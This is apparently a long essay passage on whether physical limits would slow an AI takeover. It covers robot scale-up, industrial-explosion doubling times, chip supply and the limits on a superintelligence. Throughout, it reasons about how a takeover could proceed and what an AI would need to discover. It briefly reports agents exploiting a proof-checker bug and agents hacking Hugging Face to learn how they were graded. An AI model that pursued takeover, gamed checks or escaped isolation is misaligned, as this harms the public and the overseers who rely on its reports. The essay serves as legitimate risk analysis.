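Driverless cars are further along than humanoid robots, so they give some idea of what happens once a robot works. Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. The company says its cars have a much better crash record than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's self-driving cars from its freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended the service in its other markets too, having offered it in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026,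 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A recall followed, prompted by 11 entries into closed freeway lanes (Hale 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

Eleven mistakes are very few for a fleet of thousands of cars, but they happened in situations that most human drivers handle easily. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can operate without people. Lee recalled that Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

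Both sides can cite Waymo as evidence. Cotra considers it a case where software was the bottleneck, since the cars themselves were good enough long before software could drive them. Lee points out that the software now works, but Waymo still needs years to build factories, get permission and replace most human taxi drivers. The 4,488 cars in the recall amount to about a ninth of the humanoid robots that China reportedly shipped in half a year, but they do far more useful work. Counting robots can therefore be a very poor way to judge how close AI is to doing without people.

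Some of the obstacles that slow Waymo would not slow an AI after a takeover. No regulator would ban its vehicles, and a truck that drove into a closed lane would be a problem only if the AI could not recover or replace it. But the same obstacles limit how many robots companies build and put to work before a takeover, and the AI would have to start with those robots.

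## How fast could an automated industry grow?

A small stock of robots would soon grow large if the robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. An industrial explosion is this kind of accelerating growth, in which automated industry uses its output to build more automated industry. Once AI can do physical work, how long the physical world would delay a takeover depends on how quickly automated industry doubles.

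Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages:

| Stage | Estimated speed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A one-off rise to about ten times today's physical output | Productivity gaps between workers and between firms |
| Robots run the factories | Doubling about once a year at first | What factories produce relative to the value of their equipment |
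| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Fast-breeding animals, and costs that fall as output grows |

### People taking instructions

In the first stage, AI watches manual workers through phones or body-worn sensors, advises each of them and coordinates whole factories. Forethought multiplies three gains: workers become twice as productive, better management brings a threefold gain, and office workers who have lost their jobs double the manual workforce. Together these give a twelvefold gain, which Forethought rounds to ten. The gain happens only once, so it has no doubling time, but it equals a little over three doublings. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests it could take just a few years.

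A tenfold gain looks too high. The studies behind the estimate compare average workers and firms with far better ones, and Forethought acknowledges that firms differ partly because of their equipment, which AI cannot improve by giving instructions. Twice as many workers will not double a factory's output if its machines are already busy. People would also have to accept being directed all day, and Lee doubted they would. But this stage requires no robots, so even a threefold gain would give an AI that ruled through people control of a much larger industry.

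### What a factory can make in a year

To estimate the doubling time in the second stage, Forethought compares the value a factory adds each year with the value of its buildings and machines. As an invented example, suppose a factory worth $1 billion sells $1.3 billion of machinery a year and spends $0.8 billion on steel, parts and electricity. It adds $0.5 billion of value. With no wages to pay, it could build a copy of itself in two years:

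time to build a copy = value of capital / value added per year

American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about 2.1 years to add value equal to their capital. If every new machine immediately helped make more machines, compounding would cut the doubling time to about 1.4 years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make growth two to four times faster, and estimates a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

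As a check, Forethought estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Growing that fast would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous expense, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year, assuming AI would take over the design and management work that may account for half the cost of a robot.

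Both methods use dollar values at today's prices, which include the value added by making products such as shampoo that can't be used to build machine tools. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on. Forethought's appendix concludes more cautiously than its summary, with an initial doubling time of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

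*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses the shampoo problem. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He calculated which mix of industries would grow fastest if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it did not need to replace worn-out equipment. That mix is heavy on machinery, metals and construction, and would double about once a year with 2017 production methods. Robots and computers are such a small part of it that making them ten times more expensive would change little.

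His more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a range of results. All of these allow for construction delays and costlier mining:

| How hard the factories work | Everything reinvested | Some output consumed |
|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

These speeds are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that after full automation, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Anyone using his work to estimate the delay before a takeover should therefore not assume a doubling in the first year.

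### Can industry double in weeks?

Forethought expects growth to accelerate because goods usually get cheaper to make as factories produce more of them. If the cost of building a robot halves, the same industry can build twice as many, and its growth rate doubles. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the cost to halve.

Forethought uses biology to estimate the top speed of growth. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Bacteria double even faster, but Forethought sets them aside because they may be too simple to build up to complex machines. Epoch AI agrees that the flies prove physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build.

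Epoch AI is right to discount the comparison with fruit flies. A fly can make only more flies, and it feeds on sugar that a plant has already made from air, water and sunlight, whereas a robot industry has to start with rock and make thousands of different products. Flies also keep up their pace only while the fruit lasts. Fruit flies show that the laws of physics allow a complicated object to copy itself within a week, but not whether engineers could design an industry that did so, or how long the design would take.

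Forethought also extends the trend in costs until there are 100 trillion robots, a number it thinks 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. By then the doubling time falls to a few days on cautious assumptions and to less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory can copy itself in under a second, so the trend must break down at some point, but the calculation doesn't show where.

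A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the energy needed to build solar panels would keep a solar-powered factory from copying itself so fast. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and delivers 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. That time limits how fast an industry powered by such panels can grow. Today's panels need about a year to generate the energy used to make them.

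Epoch AI cites a design by Binder that would greatly loosen this limit. His panels are plastic films about a tenth of a millimetre thick, coated with light-absorbing crystals called perovskites. Robots would unroll them on the ground and staple them down. Everything has to last only one year instead of the usual twenty-five, which saves most of the material. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories that make it, Binder calculates that the system could double in 16 days. Three other versions, with shorter lines or no batteries, could double in 9 to 23 days.

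The design depends on several assumptions:

- Robot labour is abundant, and the factories stand close together and receive supplies exactly when they need them. Delays of up to twelve days at every link would still leave a doubling time of about a month or less.
- Two-layer perovskite panels, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, survive outdoors for a year at about 25 per cent efficiency.
- A battery catalyst that has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests also lasts a year.
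- Manufacturers can make much of the equipment far lighter than today's. The delivery fleet, for example, would take about a nineteenth as much energy to build as American trucking does, relative to the goods it carries.
- Nobody has to wait for land or permission.

Even if all of this held, it would show only that the power supply could double in weeks. Binder's figure is an upper limit on growth that considers only energy, and he thinks it plausible that robots, vehicles and chips would take longer because their supply chains are much more complicated. The design does show that a sceptic cannot rely on the fact that present panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, because manufacturers build those panels to last for decades, as their customers want.

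### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

The world has made very roughly 100,000 humanoid robots so far. Reaching 100 million means multiplying that by 1,000, or about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At one doubling a year this takes ten years, and at two a year it takes five. Forethought's acceleration would shorten it further:

| Growth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| One doubling a year throughout | 10 years |
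| Two doublings a year throughout | 5 years |
| One a year at first, twice as fast after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| One a year at first, twice as fast after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| One a year at first, twice as fast after every doubling | 2 years |

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses a learning rate close to the three-doubling case. Solar panels became about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of production. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to around $10,000, about what it costs to make a car.

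Lee expected ten to twenty years to pass between a fully capable prototype and hundreds of millions of affordable robots. Going from 100,000 robots to 400 million takes twelve doublings, so even starting from 100,000, his forecast would imply a doubling every ten to twenty months. He counts from a single prototype, so the implied doubling time is even shorter. Lee and Forethought therefore hardly disagree about how quickly factories could mass-produce a robot that worked. At least thirty years of Lee's fifty-year forecast for self-sufficient AI must come from other things, such as inventing a robot that is good and durable enough to be worth copying.

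*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate that falls between the two. Denain and Rivière assumed that demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027 while people still ran the factories. They drew on cases such as American fighter planes, whose output grew 1.25-fold a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. They concluded that by the end of 2030 manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output reached the higher range and then doubled each year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2033 or 2034, six or seven years after demand took off.

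### AI chips: more of them, or better ones?

AI chips have a difficult supply chain, and customers want as many as they can get. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves about 1.7, so spending has been rising by about 70 per cent a year and doubling about every 16 months. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and spending doesn't exactly track the number of chips, because prices vary. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts actual chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU AI chips by Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent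 to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter.

Better chips help an AI run more copies of itself just as more chips do, but they don't provide more motors, mines or power stations. The 16-month figure is therefore the fairer comparison with robots. It is still impressive, because people achieved it without automating the industry. Some of the growth probably came from factories and materials that had served other customers, a source an industry can use up only once. Money is also running short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

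### The slowest part

A growing industry eventually runs out of whichever input is hardest to expand. Epoch AI found that the supply of AI chips in 2025 was limited by memory and advanced packaging (joining the finished pieces together) rather than by the processors themselves.

Precision gearboxes are the scarcest input for humanoid robots. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and Denain and Rivière calculate that the world currently makes enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 robots a year, if no other industry used any. That is about thirty times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so production could double about five times before gearboxes ran short. After that, robot production could grow only as fast as gearbox production, unless designers found a way to use fewer gearboxes per robot. Denain and Rivière think gearbox makers could raise output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if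 demand surged, because making gearboxes doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chipmaking.

Advanced chips may be harder to scale up. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that doubling their production every year could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could make up for long lead times by expanding more. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a serious weakness, because the tables show how much chipmaking equipment costs but not whether anyone could double the supply of a particular lithography machine within a year.

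Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. An economy might double every year if new factories started work as soon as someone paid for them. If each factory instead took two years to build, with all its materials going in at the start, the same economy would double every two years. It would be twice as large when a factory opened as when the materials went in, so the factory would in effect have cost twice as much. Denain and Rivière put the minimum construction time for a robot factory at six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

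Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be mining ore with 0.15 per cent. Each tonne of copper would then take about three times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock and takes hundreds of times more energy to extract, but manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because an economy that grew fourfold would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

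Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had done the other nineteen could switch to it. This works only if those people can learn the job and move to where it is done.

### Would people allow it?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the growth of an automated industry but doubts that it could stop it. "Someone would say yes," he writes. A state that banned the robots would miss out as its neighbours grew rich, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals in weapons. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

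He may be right that someone would, but one willing country might not be enough, because it would need chips and gearboxes from countries that had refused, at least until it could make its own. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculations assume full automation from the start and leave out politics.

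Another reader asked who would want all the output: "who is buying a car every other day?" As long as people are in charge and build only what they want to consume, weak demand could end the growth well before physical limits do. Arms races are an exception, because each side's purchases give the other a reason to buy more, and an AI that had already taken control would not need customers.

If people did want to stop a build-up, exponential growth would make it hard to decide when to act. After five of the ten doublings, there would be only 3.2 million robots, about 3 per cent of the final number and fewer than many industries could use. A government that waited until there were 12.5 million would have three years before the build-up was complete at one doubling a year, or eighteen months at two.

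## Do the limits on human-level AI also bind a superintelligence?

Binder estimates growth rates by assuming that an automated economy would use production methods people already know, and most of the laboratory evidence comes from AI that was less capable than a good scientist. Both apply mainly to human-level AI. A superintelligence might find better production methods or need fewer experiments, so a shortage that would delay human-level AI for years might delay a superintelligence by only weeks. It would still have to wait just as long for some things, such as a child growing up.

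The boundary between human-level AI and superintelligence is blurred. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and doing so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would together be superintelligent. But physical limits affect more AIs and smarter AIs differently. More AIs can plan and supervise more experiments at once if there are enough laboratories, while smarter AIs may see that some of the experiments are unnecessary.

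### Four ways around a shortage

An AI that made better guesses would need fewer experiments for each discovery. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who now runs Anthropic, gives an example in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A better thinker might have seen this much sooner. But biologists spent part of those years finding out how the bacterial system worked, so better thinking alone would not have saved all 25.

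An AI could also learn more from each experiment by measuring more things at once or by testing something with a larger effect. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

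A superintelligence could sometimes get around a bottleneck by using a substitute. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines that only one company makes. A beam of electrons can draw equally fine patterns, but much too slowly for a commercial factory. An AI with spare land and power and no competitors to undercut could run thousands of these slow machines, though it would still have to build them.

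Finally, an AI could make better use of the people and machines it already had. In GPT-5's project at Ginkgo, better scheduling and quicker deliveries could have saved months without any new science. Human-level AI could do much of this too, since it mostly takes ordinary competence.

### When the waiting shrinks too

In the earlier calculation with Amdahl's law, thinking became faster but the physical waiting stayed the same. To include better experiments, let the waiting become *w* times shorter:

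speed-up = 1 / (*s*/*w* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose, as before, that waiting takes up 0.3 of a project's original time, thinking takes up the other 0.7, and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. If the waiting does not change, the speed-up is about 3.3, and a ten-year programme takes about three years. If better design cuts the waiting tenfold, to 0.03 of the original time, the project takes 0.03 + 0.0007 = 0.0307 of its original time. The speed-up is then about 33, and the ten-year programme takes less than four months.

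Whether a tenfold cut is plausible depends on how long each test takes. Suppose the programme's three years of waiting consist of twelve rounds of tests, each lasting three months and depending on the one before:

| Rounds needed | Time spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 years | 3.3 |
| 6 | 18 months | 6.6 |
| 3 | 9 months | 13 |
| 1 | 3 months | 39 |

A 33-fold speed-up leaves time for one round of testing but not two, so the AI would have to succeed at the first attempt. If each test took a day instead, three years of waiting would be about 1,100 rounds, and the same speed-up would leave about 110 of those rounds for correcting mistakes. So superintelligence would probably speed up chemistry and electronics, where tests are often short, more than research on diseases that progress slowly.

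### What intelligence cannot remove

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Some come from physics, mathematics and logic. Others exist because experiments happen in real time, moving matter takes time and energy, and nobody can observe everything. They add that the list does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

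One reason is that some limits are very far away. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader estimated that an Nvidia AI chip uses about ten million times this minimum. An AI would run short of power stations long before it reached that limit. The speed of light isn't much of an obstacle on Earth either, since a signal can reach the other side of the planet in about 0.07 seconds. For an AI thinking 1,000 times faster than a person, that delay would be like a little over a minute.

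Growth times matter more. An AI could switch from mice to bacteria, which multiply much faster, but only for questions that can be studied in bacteria. Amodei points out that ageing takes decades, so researchers need a quicker sign that a drug against it is working. Even a superintelligence would have to find such a sign and check that it was reliable.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, magnify small errors until a forecast becomes useless. The time that better measurement adds to a forecast is

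extra time = doubling time of the error × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by about 40. Genewein and colleagues think economies and societies are also too complex to simulate precisely, so an AI probably could not plan every step of a year-long takeover in advance. But it could watch how people reacted and change its plans, as human politicians and generals do.

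A lack of facts may be the hardest limit for a superintelligence to overcome. Readers of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 essay about Amodei, discussed whether an AI would need experiments at all. One asked what it could mean to need them in principle if the laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others answered that those laws describe how things change, but not what exists. Even with unlimited computing power, an AI would have to know what a dog is before it could say anything useful about one. To take over, an AI might have to find out where a data centre's emergency switch is or whether a certain general would obey an order, and its enquiries might expose it.

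In the table, a limit is "binding" if AI at that level would still have to wait or do without, and "loosened" if the AI could make it much less severe. The entries are judgements, and one good experiment could change some of them.

| Limit | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light and minimum energy of computing | Binding | Binding | Laws of physics, though too distant to affect a takeover on Earth |
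| Time an organism takes to grow or respond | Binding | Binding | Only a different organism or question avoids the wait |
| Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems | Binding | Binding | Much better measurements add little time |
| Facts that no existing data contain | Binding | Binding | Someone or something has to observe them |
| Rounds of testing for a new technology | Binding | Loosened | Better guesses would save rounds, but nobody knows how many |
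| Time to build factories and power supplies | Binding | Loosened | Simpler designs would help, but machines still have to move the material |
| Tacit knowledge | Loosened | Loosened | Claude improved at pouring with practice, and a better learner would need less of it |
| Robots' hands | Binding | Unknown | It depends on whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good control software |
| Molecular machines that work the first time | Binding | Unknown | Nobody has measured most of the parts |
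| People's suspicion and refusal | Unknown | Unknown | Karnofsky thought human-level AIs could overcome it by numbers, but nobody has tested either case |

The four limits that bind both human-level AI and a superintelligence would rule out some takeover plans and slow others, but an AI could look for a plan that avoided them. To show that a superintelligence could not take over at all, a sceptic would need to settle the unknown entries, especially the one about people.

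### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei wants people to ask how much extra intelligence adds to output when everything else stays the same, as economists do for workers and machines. His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, and greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many of those limits over time.

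Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies have no bodies but can direct people and control laboratory equipment. He used the same definition when he turned to the risks of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Each copy would be only somewhat better than the best people, though a group of millions might well count as a superintelligence.

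Amodei predicts that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten also averages 100 a year. This is because he expects an unavoidable delay, since experiments take time and scientists have to repeat them with changes, but thinks AI could run many lines of research in parallel. If each line of research needs at least four years, an AI with enough laboratories could complete a thousand of them in four years, but none in one year.

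In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which a reader quotes in the discussion of the 2026 essay, Amodei questioned whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. He said intelligence can go a very long way in chess or Go, but "the real world has a lot of limiters". In biology, he said, at some point you have to try things, and you have to comply with the law or get it changed.

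Later in the same interview, Amodei said an AI that did not have to care about humans could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. The speed limit he had in mind was partly a limit on how fast AI could improve human society humanely. An AI attempting a takeover would not need drug approvals or people's consent to change. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine than a slow takeover.

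One reader discussing Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* found no argument that AI progress would stop near the top of the human range, and wondered why the essay described five to ten years with AIs only slightly smarter than the smartest people. Another replied that they did not see how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid each bottleneck, when AI would be putting more thought into the problem than civilisation has ever put into any topic. A third noted that Amodei attributes most progress in biology to a few powerful tools, such as CRISPR and better microscopes. If so, AI might also invent tools that made experiments faster. This reader thought human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, even without exotic technology.

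The critics are right that a list of bottlenecks does not prove that nobody can get around them. But a way around them might not exist, or might take years to build, and more thought would not guarantee finding one. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion was also torn, and gave a 30 to 40 per cent chance that technologies such as nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures that would capture most of a star's light) would arrive within Amodei's five to ten years, assuming powerful AI came from roughly today's methods.

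François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI's abilities, thinks that intelligence has an upper limit. In a post quoted by Noahpinion, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and compares further improvement to making an already round ball rounder. Theory partly supports him. Genewein and colleagues describe an idealised agent called AIXI, which learns from data as efficiently as possible on average across all the environments a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, and the theory does not show how close people come to the limit. One of Amodei's critics argues that people are far from it, because human intelligence varies so much among brains that all weigh about three pounds and use about 20 watts. This variation is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about how far a machine could surpass people.

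### What could delay superintelligence itself

Physical limits could also matter earlier, by slowing the work of building a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence, with forces that might counter each one:

| Obstacle | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Synthetic data, simulations and AI's own experience |
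| Money, chips, energy and materials cannot keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency and more construction |
| Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, which AI could help find |
| Research gets harder | More capable and efficient AI researchers |
| AI cannot form concepts beyond those people have given it | Large groups of AIs, and learning by interacting with the world |
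| Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | AI that helps create tests and check answers |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic, political and military rivalry |

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each obstacle matters, but they offer some guesses. They think harder research may be only a minor problem. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. By their reckoning, better hardware, better algorithms and more spending together raise the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold a year, so an AI company could run 18 times as many AI researchers in a little over a year. The calculation leaves out the experiments those researchers would still have to run. They worry more about measurement. In one case they describe, AI agents trying to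 prove mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker and used it to replace hard problems with trivial ones.

Only some of these obstacles are physical. Chips take time to manufacture, and AIs that formed new scientific concepts would have to test them against reality. That testing might limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of ordinary science. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises Narayanan's related idea that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions and learn from those failures, which takes time, and that people may not want to be the test subjects.

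Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the shortage of computing hardware. The main quantity is physical headroom:

headroom = computing available when the software for human-level AI is ready / computing that human-level AI needs

Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI and that the available computing power grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the scenario he uses, the software takes about 12 years to go from human level to superintelligence.

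- With a headroom of 8, hardware stays ahead of software and causes no delay.
- With a headroom of 2, hardware falls behind between the two levels. By Burtsev's formulas, superintelligence arrives about four years late.
- With a headroom of 0.75, there is too little hardware even for human-level AI, which arrives about a year late. Superintelligence is nearly eight years late.

Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, and the assumed hardware growth looks slow. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If all the available computing grew that fast, a headroom of 2 would become a hundredfold surplus in a little over four years, well before the software was ready. A shortage of chips matters more, though, the faster AI improves its own software. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the software takes less than six months to get from human level to superintelligence,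 and waiting for hardware would stretch those months to more than four years unless better algorithms cut the amount of computing needed.

In this model, a hardware shortage limits which AI people can run, but the software keeps improving. A large new supply of chips could therefore make several years of software progress usable at once. Burtsev acknowledges that more computing power can also speed up software research, in which case a shortage would slow that progress too.

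A chip shortage might delay superintelligence for years, but it is little reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't take over once it existed, because its developers would by then have enough hardware to run it.

### Reasoning upwards from human experts

Epoch AI's method has three steps: define a technology, state what the AI is like, and estimate the time or resources needed. Because nobody can observe a superintelligence, the method starts with AI that is easier to imagine. For example, the technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each AI might be able to do any job a person could do remotely and run on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

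Varying the assumptions about the AIs would show which ones affect the estimate. For example, if making the AIs 100 times faster hardly changed it, thinking speed would not be the bottleneck.

Epoch AI knew of only one public example that combined detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in weeks. Epoch AI is encouraged by older predictions from engineers and writers. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, described how three satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years before satellites did so. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that a full record might look much worse.

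The method can yield conclusions about superintelligence because smarter AIs could build whatever expert-level ones could. This holds only if there are as many of the smarter AIs and they have the same equipment. If each needed 100 times as much computing power, as in Burtsev's illustration, chips that could run a billion expert-level AIs would run only 10 million smarter ones. Ten million might be more than enough, but the conclusion would no longer follow automatically.

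Evidence that an obstacle would seriously slow human-level AI does not show that it would do the same to a superintelligence. Suppose a careful study found that a billion expert-level AIs would need 30 years to build a molecular factory, because they would have to go through hundreds of rounds of testing. A superintelligence might need only a tenth as many rounds, or choose a different design.

A negative result about human-level AI also applies to a superintelligence when the obstacle has nothing to do with ability. If Tsiolkovsky was right that gunpowder could not carry a rocket into space, a more brilliant engineer could not have done it with gunpowder either. But a more brilliant engineer would have used liquid fuel, as Tsiolkovsky proposed. To show that a superintelligence could not achieve some goal, a sceptic would have to rule out every way of achieving it, including ways nobody has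 thought of.

Similarly, mathematical limits often rule out perfect solutions but not good approximate ones. Genewein and colleagues note that playing perfect chess would mean searching an impossibly large number of positions, but computers play superbly without doing so. To show that such a limit would constrain a superintelligence, a sceptic would need a problem that is also hard to approximate, and theorists know much less about which problems are hard to approximate than about which are hard to solve exactly.

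### Arguing from the definition, or from today's models

Sceptics sometimes complain that "superintelligence" just means something that can overcome any obstacle, and some people do use the word in roughly that way. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* uses it for a bundle of beliefs, including that something vastly smarter than people could very quickly get around what had looked like fundamental bottlenecks. One reader objected that Bostrom and others define superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds, and treat its effect on the world as a separate question. On those definitions, Amodei could believe in superintelligence but expect less from it. The writer admitted using the word "sloppily" and offered to adopt a better term.

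The reader had the stronger argument in this exchange. If superintelligence is defined to include the power to get around bottlenecks, then a superintelligence can get around them, but nobody knows whether such a system is possible. Even a careful definition can assume too much. The definition from Genewein and colleagues requires a system to work perhaps ten times faster than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. If that requirement is read literally, a system that had to wait five years to measure patients' five-year survival would fall short at that task, however intelligent it was. Their list of physical limits shows that they did not intend this reading.

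The opposite mistake is to treat the failures of current AI as evidence about superintelligence. When Luna confused Olipop with lollipops, it revealed a weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models had already overtaken. That weakness is a poor reason to expect a superintelligence to misunderstand its customers.

Results from today's experiments can still be relevant to a superintelligence if the cause of a delay or failure lies outside the AI. Ginkgo's mixtures would need 20 hours to react whoever designed them, unless the designer found a faster reaction. Many failures are due partly to the AI and partly to something outside it. A superintelligence could probably have given the novices in Active Site's trial better advice, and might have diagnosed some of their mistakes from photographs, but the novices would still have had to do the lab work themselves.

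## How should forecasters update when an objection fails or holds?

Sceptics have been right about some physical limits and wrong about others. The table lists scores for six of their objections, each worded as a falsifiable prediction.

| Limit | Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Developers will keep powerful AI off the internet | Failed | Companies give AI agents browsers, email and bank accounts |
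| Protein folding | AI cannot predict protein structures without impossible amounts of computing | Failed | AlphaFold did so in 2020 |
| Laboratory know-how | AI will not match top virologists on a troubleshooting test before 2030 | Failed | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 |
| Novices at the bench | AI will not make beginners competent in a wet lab | Held so far | A trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit |
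| Robot hands | Robots will lack the dexterity for general manual work | Held so far | Robots do well only at narrow tasks |
| Self-sufficiency | AI cannot keep running without human workers | Untested | Nobody has tried to run the whole supply chain without people |

A prediction has failed if AI did what the prediction ruled out, or if people gave AI access that they were supposed to withhold. It has held so far if someone made a serious attempt and AI fell short. It is untested if nobody has made an attempt that could have refuted it. Each score applies only to the prediction as worded in the table. For example, AI can match virologists on a written test and still choose the next experiment badly in a real project. None of the scores shows what a superintelligence could do.

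Isolation has also failed where companies tried to maintain it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

### Selective memory and moved goalposts

Half of these predictions have failed, but that doesn't mean half of all bottleneck objections fail. A list that began with driverless cars, household robots and nanotechnology would give the sceptics a much better record.

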